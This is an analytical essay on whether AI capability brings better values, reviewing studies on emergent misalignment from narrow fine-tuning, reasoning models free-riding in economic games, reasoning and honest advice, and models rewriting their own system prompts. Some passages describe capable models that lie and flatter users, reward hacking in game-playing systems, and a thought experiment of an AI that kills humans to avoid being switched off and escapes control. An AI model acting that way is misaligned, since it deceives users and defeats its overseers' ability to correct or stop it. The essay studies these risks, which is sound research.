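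This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learning from text rules out understanding, but it doesn't show that models understand the values they express. Chemists can check a textbook against experiments. Huh and colleagues describe a similar check for colours. A model that learns only from text and a model that learns only from images arrange colours in much the same way, which also resembles how people see them. Values have no obvious equivalent, and the same paper mentions the difficulty of conveying "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture. Nearly everything a model learns about values comes through what people have said and done, so agreement between models can't show whether they have found good reasons or only common opinions.

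Researchers could test this by training increasingly capable models on the writing of a society that accepted slavery. If models only recover the values in their text, the more capable ones should defend slavery more consistently. If learning those values leads to understanding, the more capable ones should become more critical, perhaps by identifying conflicts between the society's arguments for slavery and its beliefs about cruelty in other cases. But such societies also had critics, and a model that copied their objections would look like one that had derived them independently. Researchers would have to remove the critics' writing before training and then check whether the models still produced the same arguments.

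## Experiments that change values or reasoning separately

Researchers can test whether values depend on capability by changing one of them in an existing model and measuring the effect on the other. This is faster and cheaper than training a whole series of models on carefully selected text. Comparing a model with an altered copy of itself also removes most of the confounds that affect comparisons between different models, so any change larger than the noise must come from the alteration.

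Researchers can change either a model's values or its reasoning, then test whether the other changes too. For example, they can retrain a model to have different values and test whether it still reasons as well as before. If it does, its old values weren't necessary for it to reason that well. But reasoning might still normally influence values, because the retraining could have overpowered that influence.

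Researchers can also leave the model as it is and have it reason for longer before answering. For example, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgements about healthcare, ran seven models with reasoning mode both on and off. If reasoning leads to better ends, the answers should improve with reasoning on. But a changed answer doesn't show whether the model has adopted a new end or found a better means to an old one. Extra reasoning also only gives a model more time to use what it has learned, and models differ in capability for other reasons too.

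### Retraining a model to agree with a citizens' assembly

*Utility Engineering* includes an experiment in changing a model's values, which the paper calls utility control. The researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small chat model, to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, a random sample of the public meets to discuss a political question. In the simulation, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the citizens. For each pair of outcomes, it took on six profiles based on US census data, each with a random party affiliation, and each simulated citizen voted for one of the two outcomes.

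If p is the proportion of citizens who voted for the first outcome, the training reduced

−p log P(first) − (1 − p) log P(second)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. This quantity is lowest when the model's probabilities match the vote, so a vote of four to two teaches the model to choose the first outcome about two-thirds of the time.

The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before the training and 90.6% afterwards, and its political bias was visibly smaller. The training used about 10,000 questions, each twice, which is very little text compared with pre-training.

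The test questions were new to the model, but it had probably seen most of their outcomes in training. The researchers made 12,746 questions from only 373 outcomes and kept a fifth of the questions for testing, so the average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. A model could therefore do well on the test by learning where each outcome stood in the assembly's ranking, even if it couldn't apply the assembly's values to anything unfamiliar.

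The researchers also checked whether the model's answers to open questions still matched its preferences after the training. The match rate was 36.6% before the training and 30.0% afterwards, which they take as a sign that the model was still using its utilities. But the model already agreed with the assembly on most questions before the training, so even if its answers to open questions had not changed, many would still have matched its new preferences.

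This result is a dissociation only if the model kept its general capability. The researchers added a second term to the training objective that penalised changes in the model's internal representation of ordinary text, and they report that this preserved its performance. However, they don't support this with capability benchmark scores from before and after the training. The fall from 36.6% to 30.0% can't replace those scores, because it concerns whether two kinds of answer agree, not whether the model can still solve problems.

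If the observation is correct, it is some evidence that values and reasoning are separable. If they were a single competence, changing the model's preferences would have disturbed everything else, so the two parts of the training objective should have conflicted. But the change in preferences was mild, and a defender of the unity thesis could say that the training replaced one set of reasonable political opinions with another. She would find it harder to explain a model that learned to prefer asteroid strikes and remained just as good at mathematics.

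### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow kind of example can make its conduct clearly worse on questions that have little to do with those examples, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, because the retrained model gives much worse answers to some questions than to others.

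This could mean that values are easy to change. If a small amount of training on one subject can spoil a model's conduct on many others, its good conduct can't have been deeply rooted in its ability to reason. The result could also mean that values are hard to change one at a time. A model that learned only the narrow lesson would have kept its good conduct elsewhere, so the spread of bad conduct suggests that its values are connected.

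The study by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues offers some support for the second reading. They varied the schedule of one narrow fine-tuning, looking for a version of the model that learned the lesson equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong examples. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. The changes on prompts like those in the training data had moderate to high overlap with the changes on unrelated test questions, as we would expect if the training had altered something the model uses in both cases.

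Their third result helps to explain the unevenness. The researchers could partly predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on that question beforehand. The damage therefore depends on the original model as well as on the training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes a single change from good to bad that affects every question equally.

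Even if a model's values form a bundle, these results concern only how those values are connected to each other. Values can change together without reasoning changing, as when a soldier switches sides and many of his loyalties change but he reads a map as well as before. The unity thesis requires a connection between values and reasoning.

To find out whether a model's reasoning changes along with its values, researchers have to measure capability as well as conduct. Suppose the share of harmful answers rises from 1% to 20% while the score on a science exam falls from 80 to 79. That would be clear evidence that values can change with little effect on reasoning. If the exam score fell to 50, the harmful answers might instead be a symptom of general confusion. Reading the harmful answers also helps distinguish these cases, since a cunning answer takes more competence than a garbled one.

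### Reasoning and cooperation

The second kind of experiment has been done with economic games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from a study that found people who decided quickly were more likely to cooperate. Li and Shirado tested whether language models likewise cooperate less when they reason.

In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and choose whether to contribute them to a common project. The game doubles the contributions and divides the total equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 100. But each player gets back only 50 of the 100 points she contributes, so she always ends up with more by keeping them. If the other three contribute and she doesn't, she gets 250.

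GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When the researchers had it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, the rate fell to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and answer again reduced cooperation by 57.7%. Some fall was likely regardless of how reasoning affects cooperation, because a rate of 96% has little room to rise. But random changes to the answers would have moved the rate towards 50%, and with 15 steps it fell well below that.

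The request to reflect ("consider the outcomes and respond again") may also have affected the result by suggesting that the model's first answer was wrong. People who are asked "Are you sure?" often change their answer without having thought of a better one.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, running each model 100 times on each game. In the dictator game, a player decides how many of her 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double.

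| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

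Cooperation fell in every row, but only the last row compares a model with itself. The researchers assume that the two models in each of the other pairs have similar foundations. But OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o and trained it specifically to reason, so the difference between them may come from that training rather than the reasoning itself. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where nothing but the reasoning mode changed, cooperation in the two games with a yes-or-no choice fell by only four and six percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in those games even without a reasoning mode.

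Reasoning models were also often less willing to punish selfishness. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o gave up points to punish the offender in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. But DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 in the same game, so this result doesn't hold across companies.

When GPT-4o and o1 played repeated games in mixed groups, the o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players by free-riding on their contributions. But groups with more o1 players earned less. After ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups had earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups.

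### What the reasoning models were trying to do

A more elaborate game gave a similar overall result. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let its members reward or punish each other at their own expense. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the total among that group's members. Each player would get 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated and 40 if everyone free-rode, including an allowance for rewards and punishments.

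| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.88 | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 29.5% | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 7.2% | 43.71 |
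| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.4% | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3% | 39.83 |

The four models without a reasoning mode contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Llama 3.3 70B contributed slightly more than the people in an earlier experiment, who averaged 18.3 tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't automatically make models more cooperative, and that cooperation may need to be trained separately.

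However, the three rows for o3-mini do not support the view that more reasoning makes a given model contribute less. They are the only rows that keep the model the same and vary the amount of reasoning, and the average contribution rises with reasoning, from 9.28 to 12.57. The payoff falls as reasoning increases, possibly because the high setting also had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards, and each punishment destroys four tokens. The figures for high reasoning come from a single run, so the trend could be due to chance. The figures for o1-preview also come from a single run.

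The models' explanations give some idea of why they played as they did. Models whose cooperation collapsed were more likely to mention free-riding and the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Models that became more cooperative were 63.4 percentage points more likely to argue for cooperation than models whose cooperation collapsed.

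Yet in the example given for Llama 3.3 70B, part of the model's stated reason for contributing all 20 tokens was that this would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own. Without rewards from other players, this is a mistake, since a player in a group of seven gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one contributed. Llama also mentioned such rewards, which might have made up the difference. But if a model cooperates because it has miscalculated how to maximise its own payoff, better reasoning will make it less cooperative without making its goals any worse.

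It also isn't clear that the defecting models were selfish in the ordinary sense. The prompts described a game with points or tokens but didn't say what a player should aim for. Taking an opponent's queen at chess isn't unkind, and a model may likewise take the aim of a game to be the highest possible score. In one check, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented the situation as a story instead. Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini behaved much as before, which suggests that the game wording doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

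The dictator game may be the best measure of generosity, because the partner's actions don't affect the outcome. In this game, o1 gave 42.0% of its points and GPT-4o gave 49.6%, a much smaller difference than in the other two games. All four reasoning models still gave less than their counterparts. The results therefore count against the idea that more reasoning reliably makes a model more generous, even if they exaggerate how selfish it becomes.

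### Reasoning and honesty

Reasoning seems to have a better effect on advice about honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which the user loses something by telling the truth. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The model has to recommend either giving the colleague credit or accepting the praise.

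The researchers tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model answered both immediately and after reasoning for up to 64 sentences. Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option in about 80% of cases, though less strongly when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made them significantly more likely to choose the honest option, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Gemini 3 Flash, a more capable model, also became more honest with reasoning, but the length of the reasoning made little difference.

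Experiments have found the opposite in people, who tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. The comparison is also cleaner than most of those in the economic games, because the same model answers with and without reasoning. At first sight, the result is what the unity thesis predicts.

How the effect works gives the thesis less support. If the models were discovering good reasons to be honest, their reasoning should lead up to their recommendations. The researchers took Gemma 3 27B's reasoning, removed any passage that gave the answer away, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the recommendation. Gemini predicted correctly for about 97% of the reasoning that ended in an honest recommendation, but for only 53% of the reasoning that ended in a deceptive one. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

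The reasoning reveals more about the recommendation than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the second figure as no better than chance. Gemini predicted deception in about 53% of the deceptive cases and only 3% of the honest ones, so its predictions of deception were nearly always right. But it missed almost half of the deceptive cases after reading nearly a thousand words of reasoning for each.

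Reasoning also changed different models' answers on different dilemmas. Of the dilemmas where reasoning changed at least one of two models' answers from deceptive to honest, it changed both models' answers in only 17% on average. We would expect more overlap if reasoning were leading all the models to the same moral considerations.

The researchers suggest that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so anything that disturbs the model, including reasoning, tends to move it towards honesty. They found that deceptive answers changed much more often than honest ones when they reworded the dilemma, asked again, or added random noise to the model's internal activity. Sometimes just asking the model to reason brought out the honest answer before it had written any reasoning.

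Part of this asymmetry may arise because honest answers are more common to begin with. Suppose a model answers each dilemma at random, recommending honesty 80% of the time. If we ask it again, about 80% of its deceptive answers will become honest, while only about 20% of its honest answers will become deceptive. The deceptive answers will look less stable even though the model still recommends honesty at the same rate. A difference in stability therefore can't by itself explain why reasoning raises the overall rate of honest recommendations.

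A further test avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of cases in which a model had given the same answer and gradually changed its internal state from that of one case to that of the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the answer stayed the same throughout for all 192 honest pairs but for only 161 of the 192 deceptive pairs. In Qwen 3 4B, it stayed the same for every pair of both kinds until the researchers added noise. So honest answers seem to be more stable than deceptive ones in at least some models. All of these models had been through post-training, and the researchers ask whether that training makes deception less stable. If it does, reasoning may bring out the values that developers trained into the model, and a model trained to be dishonest might become more dishonest when it reasons.

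The experiment also measures only what a model recommends to someone else, who will lose out by being honest. Many people who would advise a friend to give up the raise would keep quiet about their own. In the games, the model itself gains or loses, if only points. This may be one reason reasoning appears to help in one setting and hurt in the other. Another possible reason is that reasoning moves a model towards the standard answer to each kind of problem. In economics textbooks, a self-interested player contributes nothing to a public good, while the usual recommendation in advice columns is to tell the truth.

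### Reasoning and moral verdicts

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, generally favour saving the five in both cases. Many other people would divert the trolley but not push the man.

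Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and asked whether better reasoning would make language models more utilitarian. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with four newer OpenAI models and many different wordings, and the reported difference disappeared on the trolley problem. GPT-4o had seemed less utilitarian because it often refused to answer when the user asked "Should I...?" When asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models, with or without reasoning, tended to give the utilitarian answer.

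On the footbridge problem, the reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian across wordings, although they often refused to answer or gave a non-utilitarian answer. This is some evidence that reasoning can affect moral verdicts. But the models' safety training affected the trolley results so strongly that Himmelreich considers any test with a single wording unreliable.

Comparisons between companies are also harder because "thinking mode" may mean different things at different companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) raises this issue in a study of five leading models and 100 moral scenarios. One company's setting might only lengthen the model's reasoning, while another's might switch to a model with different training. In the second case, the setting's effect would reflect the change in training as well as any change in reasoning.

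Philosophers who reason very well disagree about which verdict on the footbridge dilemma is correct, so a model that becomes more utilitarian when it reasons hasn't clearly become better or worse. Reasoning also made most of the models tested on ladders of outcomes more coherent, but that doesn't clearly make them better or worse either.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let six models decide what they should be like, whereas researchers chose the values or the problem in all the experiments above. The models could rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and then adopted it, revised it or declared the work finished.

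The experiment had 54 runs, nine for each model. In a third of the runs the model had no assigned goal, in another third the goal was to make itself happier, and in the rest it was to make itself better, in whatever sense the model chose. Most runs could continue for up to 20 rounds.

Stroganov analysed the first and last prompts of every run to find out which values the models endorsed. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of the nine runs for every model. So did helpfulness, except with GPT-4o, which included it in only four. Some values were more characteristic of particular models, such as playfulness for Grok-4 and acknowledging uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value.

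The shared values were already in the first prompts, so the models didn't arrive at them through repeated revision. Judging by keywords, in 22 of the 54 runs the model included honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty in its prompt and later dropped it. Sometimes this was because the prompt had become shorter. One run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with an eight-word prompt, which still put truth first.

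The final prompts were more alike when the same model had written them. The study measured the overlap between two prompts by dividing the number of values they share by the number that appear in either. If one prompt mentions honesty, safety and care, and another mentions honesty, safety and growth, they share two of four values, so their overlap is 0.5. The average overlap was 0.59 for prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models. The difference is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance.

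The models also stayed close to where they started. Stroganov asked five of them about their values without a self-written prompt, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own original answers than to any other model's. This suggests that the process mostly brought out values the models already had. If reflection led capable models towards the same good goals, their differences should shrink as they revise. Testing this would require comparing the final overlap of 0.48 with the overlap at the start.

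The shared values are also weak evidence that the models have good goals. Of the three, only honesty has much moral content, since a swindler can also be clear and curious. Developers had already trained all six models to be honest and helpful assistants, so it isn't surprising that they describe themselves that way. When the goal was their own happiness, most of them stopped mentioning the user. On average, the user appeared in 99% of the prompts that models wrote to improve themselves, but in only 31% of those they wrote to become happier. The instruction affected whose interests the prompts mentioned, even though they still used many of the same words for values.

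Writing a value into a prompt may not affect a model's conduct. To test whether the revisions made any difference, Stroganov had models answer the same question under an old prompt and its replacement, then had a judge compare the answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. In 20 comparisons for GPT-4o, the judge never reliably preferred either answer, although in one extended run GPT-4o had revised its prompt for 101 rounds and described its changes as improvements. For Claude Opus 4.5, the judge preferred the new prompt's answer in seven of ten comparisons. For GPT-5.1, it preferred the new prompt's answer in three of 18 comparisons and the old prompt's in eight.

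None of the models considered that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance. A model that can't tell whether a revision has improved its answers will probably also struggle to tell whether one has improved its values. That honesty persisted in these prompts may therefore show only that the models had no reason to remove it, not that they examined it and found it worth keeping.

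## The argument from these findings to the unity of reasoning and ends

More capable models know more about ethics, have more orderly preferences and agree with each other more. A defender of the predictive unity thesis can cite all of this, but none of it is directly about good ends, so she needs further premises. Her argument could go like this:

1. A model's capabilities score measures how well it reasons.
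2. Tests of a model's moral knowledge, preferences and conduct reveal its ends.
3. More capable models have better ends, not just more similar ones.
4. They have better ends because they reason better.
5. The trend will continue when models surpass human beings.

If all five premises are true, we can expect the most capable future systems to have the best ends. But each premise could fail separately. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

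### Solving problems and choosing them

The best reason to think that capabilities scores measure reasoning is that a single component accounts for most of the variation in scores on tests as different as school mathematics and medicine. A general ability to reason would explain this.

However, reasoning well about how to reach a goal may be different from reasoning well about which goals to have. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) call the first ability instrumental intelligence. They define general intelligence to also include stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding which goals matter and may give up a battle to win the war.

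Capability benchmarks put a model in the soldier's position. A mathematics question, for example, comes with a fixed goal, and the model isn't scored on its judgment of whether that goal is worth pursuing. The defender of the unity thesis could reply that soldiers' skills and generals' skills tend to go together, so a high score is a sign of both. That may be true, but it is close to what the thesis claims, so she can't assume it when arguing for the thesis.

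Müller and Cannon draw the distinction for a different purpose, which is to show that the usual argument that AI is an existential threat is unsound. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but they think an AI would need general intelligence to escape our control.

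They imagine a Go program so intelligent that it realises it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. If the program can think of that, they ask, why couldn't it realise that some things are more important than winning at Go? They conclude that no single notion of intelligence is both broad enough for the program to be dangerous and narrow enough that it couldn't question its goal.

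This doesn't mean a superintelligence would be safe. Müller and Cannon mention that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction would be ethically best, and they think there are some arguments for this view. An AI that was better than us at choosing ends might choose ends we would want to prevent.

### Moral judgement without motivation

The next premise is that tests of values reveal a model's ends. This is easiest to defend on a modest notion of a goal like Dung's, where attributing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour. If a model reliably prefers a fall in poverty to a kayak, however the question is worded, it has at least part of what we mean by an end.

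But the pattern depends on the test. Models that rank outcomes consistently may not work harder for the ones they rank highest, and knowing the right answer to an ethics question is even further from having good ends. Philosophers illustrate this with the amoralist, who fully understands morality but feels no motivation to follow it. Such a person might write excellent papers on ethics and would get full marks on a multiple-choice ethics test.

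Some philosophers deny that such a person is possible. According to a strong form of moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some reason or motivation to do it. Dung discusses an argument by Olle Häggström that combines internalism with moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If those truths exist and are knowable, a superintelligence would know them, and if internalism is true, it would be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

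Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how intelligent beings will behave. An internalist can say that the amoral professor uses moral words without sincerely judging anything to be wrong, and can say the same about an AI that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Dung calls this "not comforting." Many internalists also hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

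Internalism makes the premise harder to establish. If a sincere moral judgement requires motivation, correct answers on an ethics test can't show that a model has made any moral judgements. Researchers would first have to find out what motivates the model, and the evidence about how models behave is much less favourable than the evidence about what they know.

Müller and Cannon could object that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Dung replies that the final goals of human beings may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This seems doubtful as a full account of human ends, since a hunger striker still has the drive to eat but gives something else priority. Dung also replies, more convincingly, that people and AI systems are very different, and that training may fix an AI's goals in a way that has no equivalent in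 human life.

### From coherent goals to good ones

Capable models state some good preferences, such as for less poverty and more happiness, and we don't need a theory of ethics to know that these are better than the reverse. But in some studies the more capable models were also more sycophantic and lied more often, and agreement among capable models on disputed questions doesn't show that they are right.

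The defender might argue instead that coherence itself leads to good ends. Petersen (2016) defends a version of this idea in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He begins with how hard it is to specify even a silly goal. If an AI is meant to make as many paperclips as possible, do staples count? What about clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because the AI has turned all the paper and people into more clips? Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its final goal is.

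Learning a final goal seems impossible, though. If the AI changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to reveal a deeper goal it already had. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers that an agent can make a vague goal more precise by looking for the version that best fits its other aims and its beliefs about the world. Coherence can guide this search without being a further goal.

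He then argues that a coherent agent would take account of others. He borrows Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, does not care what happens to her on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, but she knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. To avoid such conflicts, an agent has to make plans that are compatible with the goals of its future selves.

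Software can split or copy itself, which blurs the line between its future self and someone else. Petersen therefore expects a coherent AI to treat its successors much like its future selves. It would also see itself as a successor of its designers, and see its designers' goals as connected to other people's. Working out its own goal would then lead it to look for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

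The last steps of this ingenious argument are hard to accept. An AI could accept that it has no sharp boundaries and still care much less about people than about copies of itself, just as midnight is dark even though there is no sharp line between day and night. Understanding where a goal came from also doesn't commit anyone to sharing it. A woman who knows exactly why her parents raised her to take over the family business can become a musician without being incoherent.

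Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He accepts that it is highly controversial whether coherence alone makes an agent ethical, and mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. His argument also doesn't apply to an AI with a goal simple enough to program in full, such as making clips of one exact size and alloy.

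The findings about language models give Petersen's argument little support. Researchers have mostly tested whether models' preferences among described outcomes form an order, which is a small part of what he means by coherence.

### Are more intelligent people better?

Even if more capable models did have better ends, better reasoning might not be the cause, since shared training text and developers' choices could produce the same pattern. The best defence of the claim that better reasoning leads to better ends is Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethically relevant features develop together. If so, we should be able to see a connection between the two in people.

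*Safetywashing* lists a short argument of this kind, headed "Smarter AIs will be more moral", among its "dubious intuitive arguments". The argument starts from a positive correlation between intelligence and prosocial or cooperative behaviour in people. It adds that cooperation is useful for almost any goal, so AIs that have to deal with deception and aggression will form mutually beneficial alliances with humans. The paper also lists the opposing point that sociopaths can be intelligent and morally aware without being inclined to act morally.

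For the human correlation, they cite Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019), *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?* In the study, 518 undergraduates took a test of abstract reasoning and completed questionnaires about altruism, empathy and moral identity, meaning how important being moral was to their sense of self. Students who reasoned better reported more prosocial behaviour, and empathy and moral identity could account for the link. But the students were reporting their own behaviour, and those who think of themselves as moral may overstate how prosocial they are.

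A much larger Swedish study, by the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson, relied mainly on official records. Stewart-Williams reports in *Smarter People Are More Prosocial* that it covered 1.2 million people, and the more intelligent were more likely to vote, give to charity and own an environmentally friendly car. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), the correlations weakened somewhat in comparisons between twins but didn't disappear. Family background is therefore unlikely to explain the whole connection.

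Income didn't explain the link either, but education explained part of it. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* points out that schools often teach civic duties. If intelligent people vote more partly because they spend longer in schools that tell them to, that part of the effect resembles post-training more than insight. Stewart-Williams suggests several other mechanisms, including better moral reasoning and faster learning of moral norms. Better reasoning might help people recognize bad norms, whereas faster learning would make intelligent people in a cruel society better at following its norms.

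The clearest figure for the size of the effect comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* describes a meta-analysis of experiments at American colleges, which found that the cooperation rate was 5–8% higher for each extra 100 points in a college's average SAT score. This difference between colleges may not hold between individual students, because colleges with high scores also differ in wealth, in whom they admit and perhaps in how well the players know each other.

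Cooperation in a repeated game also needn't be moral. Suppose two players get 3 points each in a round when both cooperate and 1 each when both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. In a single round, a selfish player does best by cheating. But if she expects about ten rounds and her partner will cooperate only until she cheats, cheating from the start earns her 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total. Cooperating earns her 30. She needs foresight to see this, but she doesn't need to care about her partner.

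The experiments fit this explanation. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) compared groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and found that intelligence greatly increased cooperation in the long run. They report that the effect was strong in games with a trade-off between short-run gains and long-run losses. These are the games in which we would expect intelligence to help a player who wanted only to win as many points as possible.

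In *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, Dolan (2025) reports on two studies in which people with higher cognitive ability endorsed all the moral values measured less strongly. They may just be more reluctant to agree strongly with general statements, so this doesn't show that they behave worse. But it does count against the idea that more intelligent people care more about morality.

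The human evidence supports a modest link between intelligence and some kinds of helpful behaviour. The link is harder to apply to machines because nearly all the people in these studies already cared about someone. Intelligence may help kind people find effective ways to be kind without being the reason they are kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom as saying that a member of an intelligent social species might feel loyalty to its group and resent free-riders, but an artificial mind need not care about such things at all.

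### Surpassing human beings

The last premise extends the trend beyond the human level. In support of it, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) allows that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of cognition. If machines can find new mathematical proofs, perhaps they can also find moral considerations that all philosophers have missed.

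But a model that has improved by learning what people think is right may stop improving once it has learned that. Even if it kept improving, our tests would not show it. If people wrote the answers to an ethics benchmark and got 5% of them wrong, a model that copied human opinion perfectly would score 100%, while a perfect moral judge would score only 95%. Go programs could surpass human players because the rules of Go determine who has won, but we have no similar rules for settling moral questions.

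A model might still make progress by finding conflicts among judgements people already accept, as human reformers have often done. This is plausible for modest improvements, but it requires that most of the model's initial judgements are right and that the model changes its values in response to the conflicts it finds.

The link between intelligence and cooperation could also weaken at this point. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that players of the prisoner's dilemma cooperated less when they had information about each other's intelligence. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less able. Every human would be a less able partner to a superintelligence. The differences between players in a laboratory are tiny by comparison, so we can't predict an AI's behaviour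 from this experiment. But it suggests that findings about cooperation between rough equals may not apply when one side is far more intelligent, especially if that side no longer gains much by cooperating.

### The argument from dissociation

Opponents of the unity thesis can also argue from the data:

1. Researchers can change a model's values without changing how well it reasons.
2. They couldn't do this if reasoning about facts and reasoning about ends were a single competence.
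3. Therefore, these are separate competences.
4. Therefore, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is.

The evidence for the opening premise is suggestive but incomplete, because the experiment that gave a model the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly made only a mild change and didn't report capability scores from before and after. Dung offers a cleaner example from reinforcement learning, where the same methods can make a system excellent at maximising almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points by going round in circles for ever. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems with an equally wide range of rewards.

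The final step of the argument goes too far, because dissociations in current models can't establish the orthogonality thesis for a superintelligence. Two competences can be separate at one level and depend on each other at a higher one. A child can be good at arithmetic and bad at reading, but would find it very hard to become a mathematician without learning to read. The dissociations are examples of what should be possible if the thesis is true, but its main support still comes from arguments like Bostrom's about what intelligence is.

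Correlations are even less useful for refuting the thesis. If engineers inspected every large bridge and ignored the small ones, large bridges would collapse less often, and the correlation between size and safety might be nearly perfect. But it would still be possible to build a large bridge that collapses, and if someone dismissed the engineers because large bridges are safe, large bridges would soon start to collapse. Similarly, a correlation between capability and good values describes only the models that developers have chosen to build.

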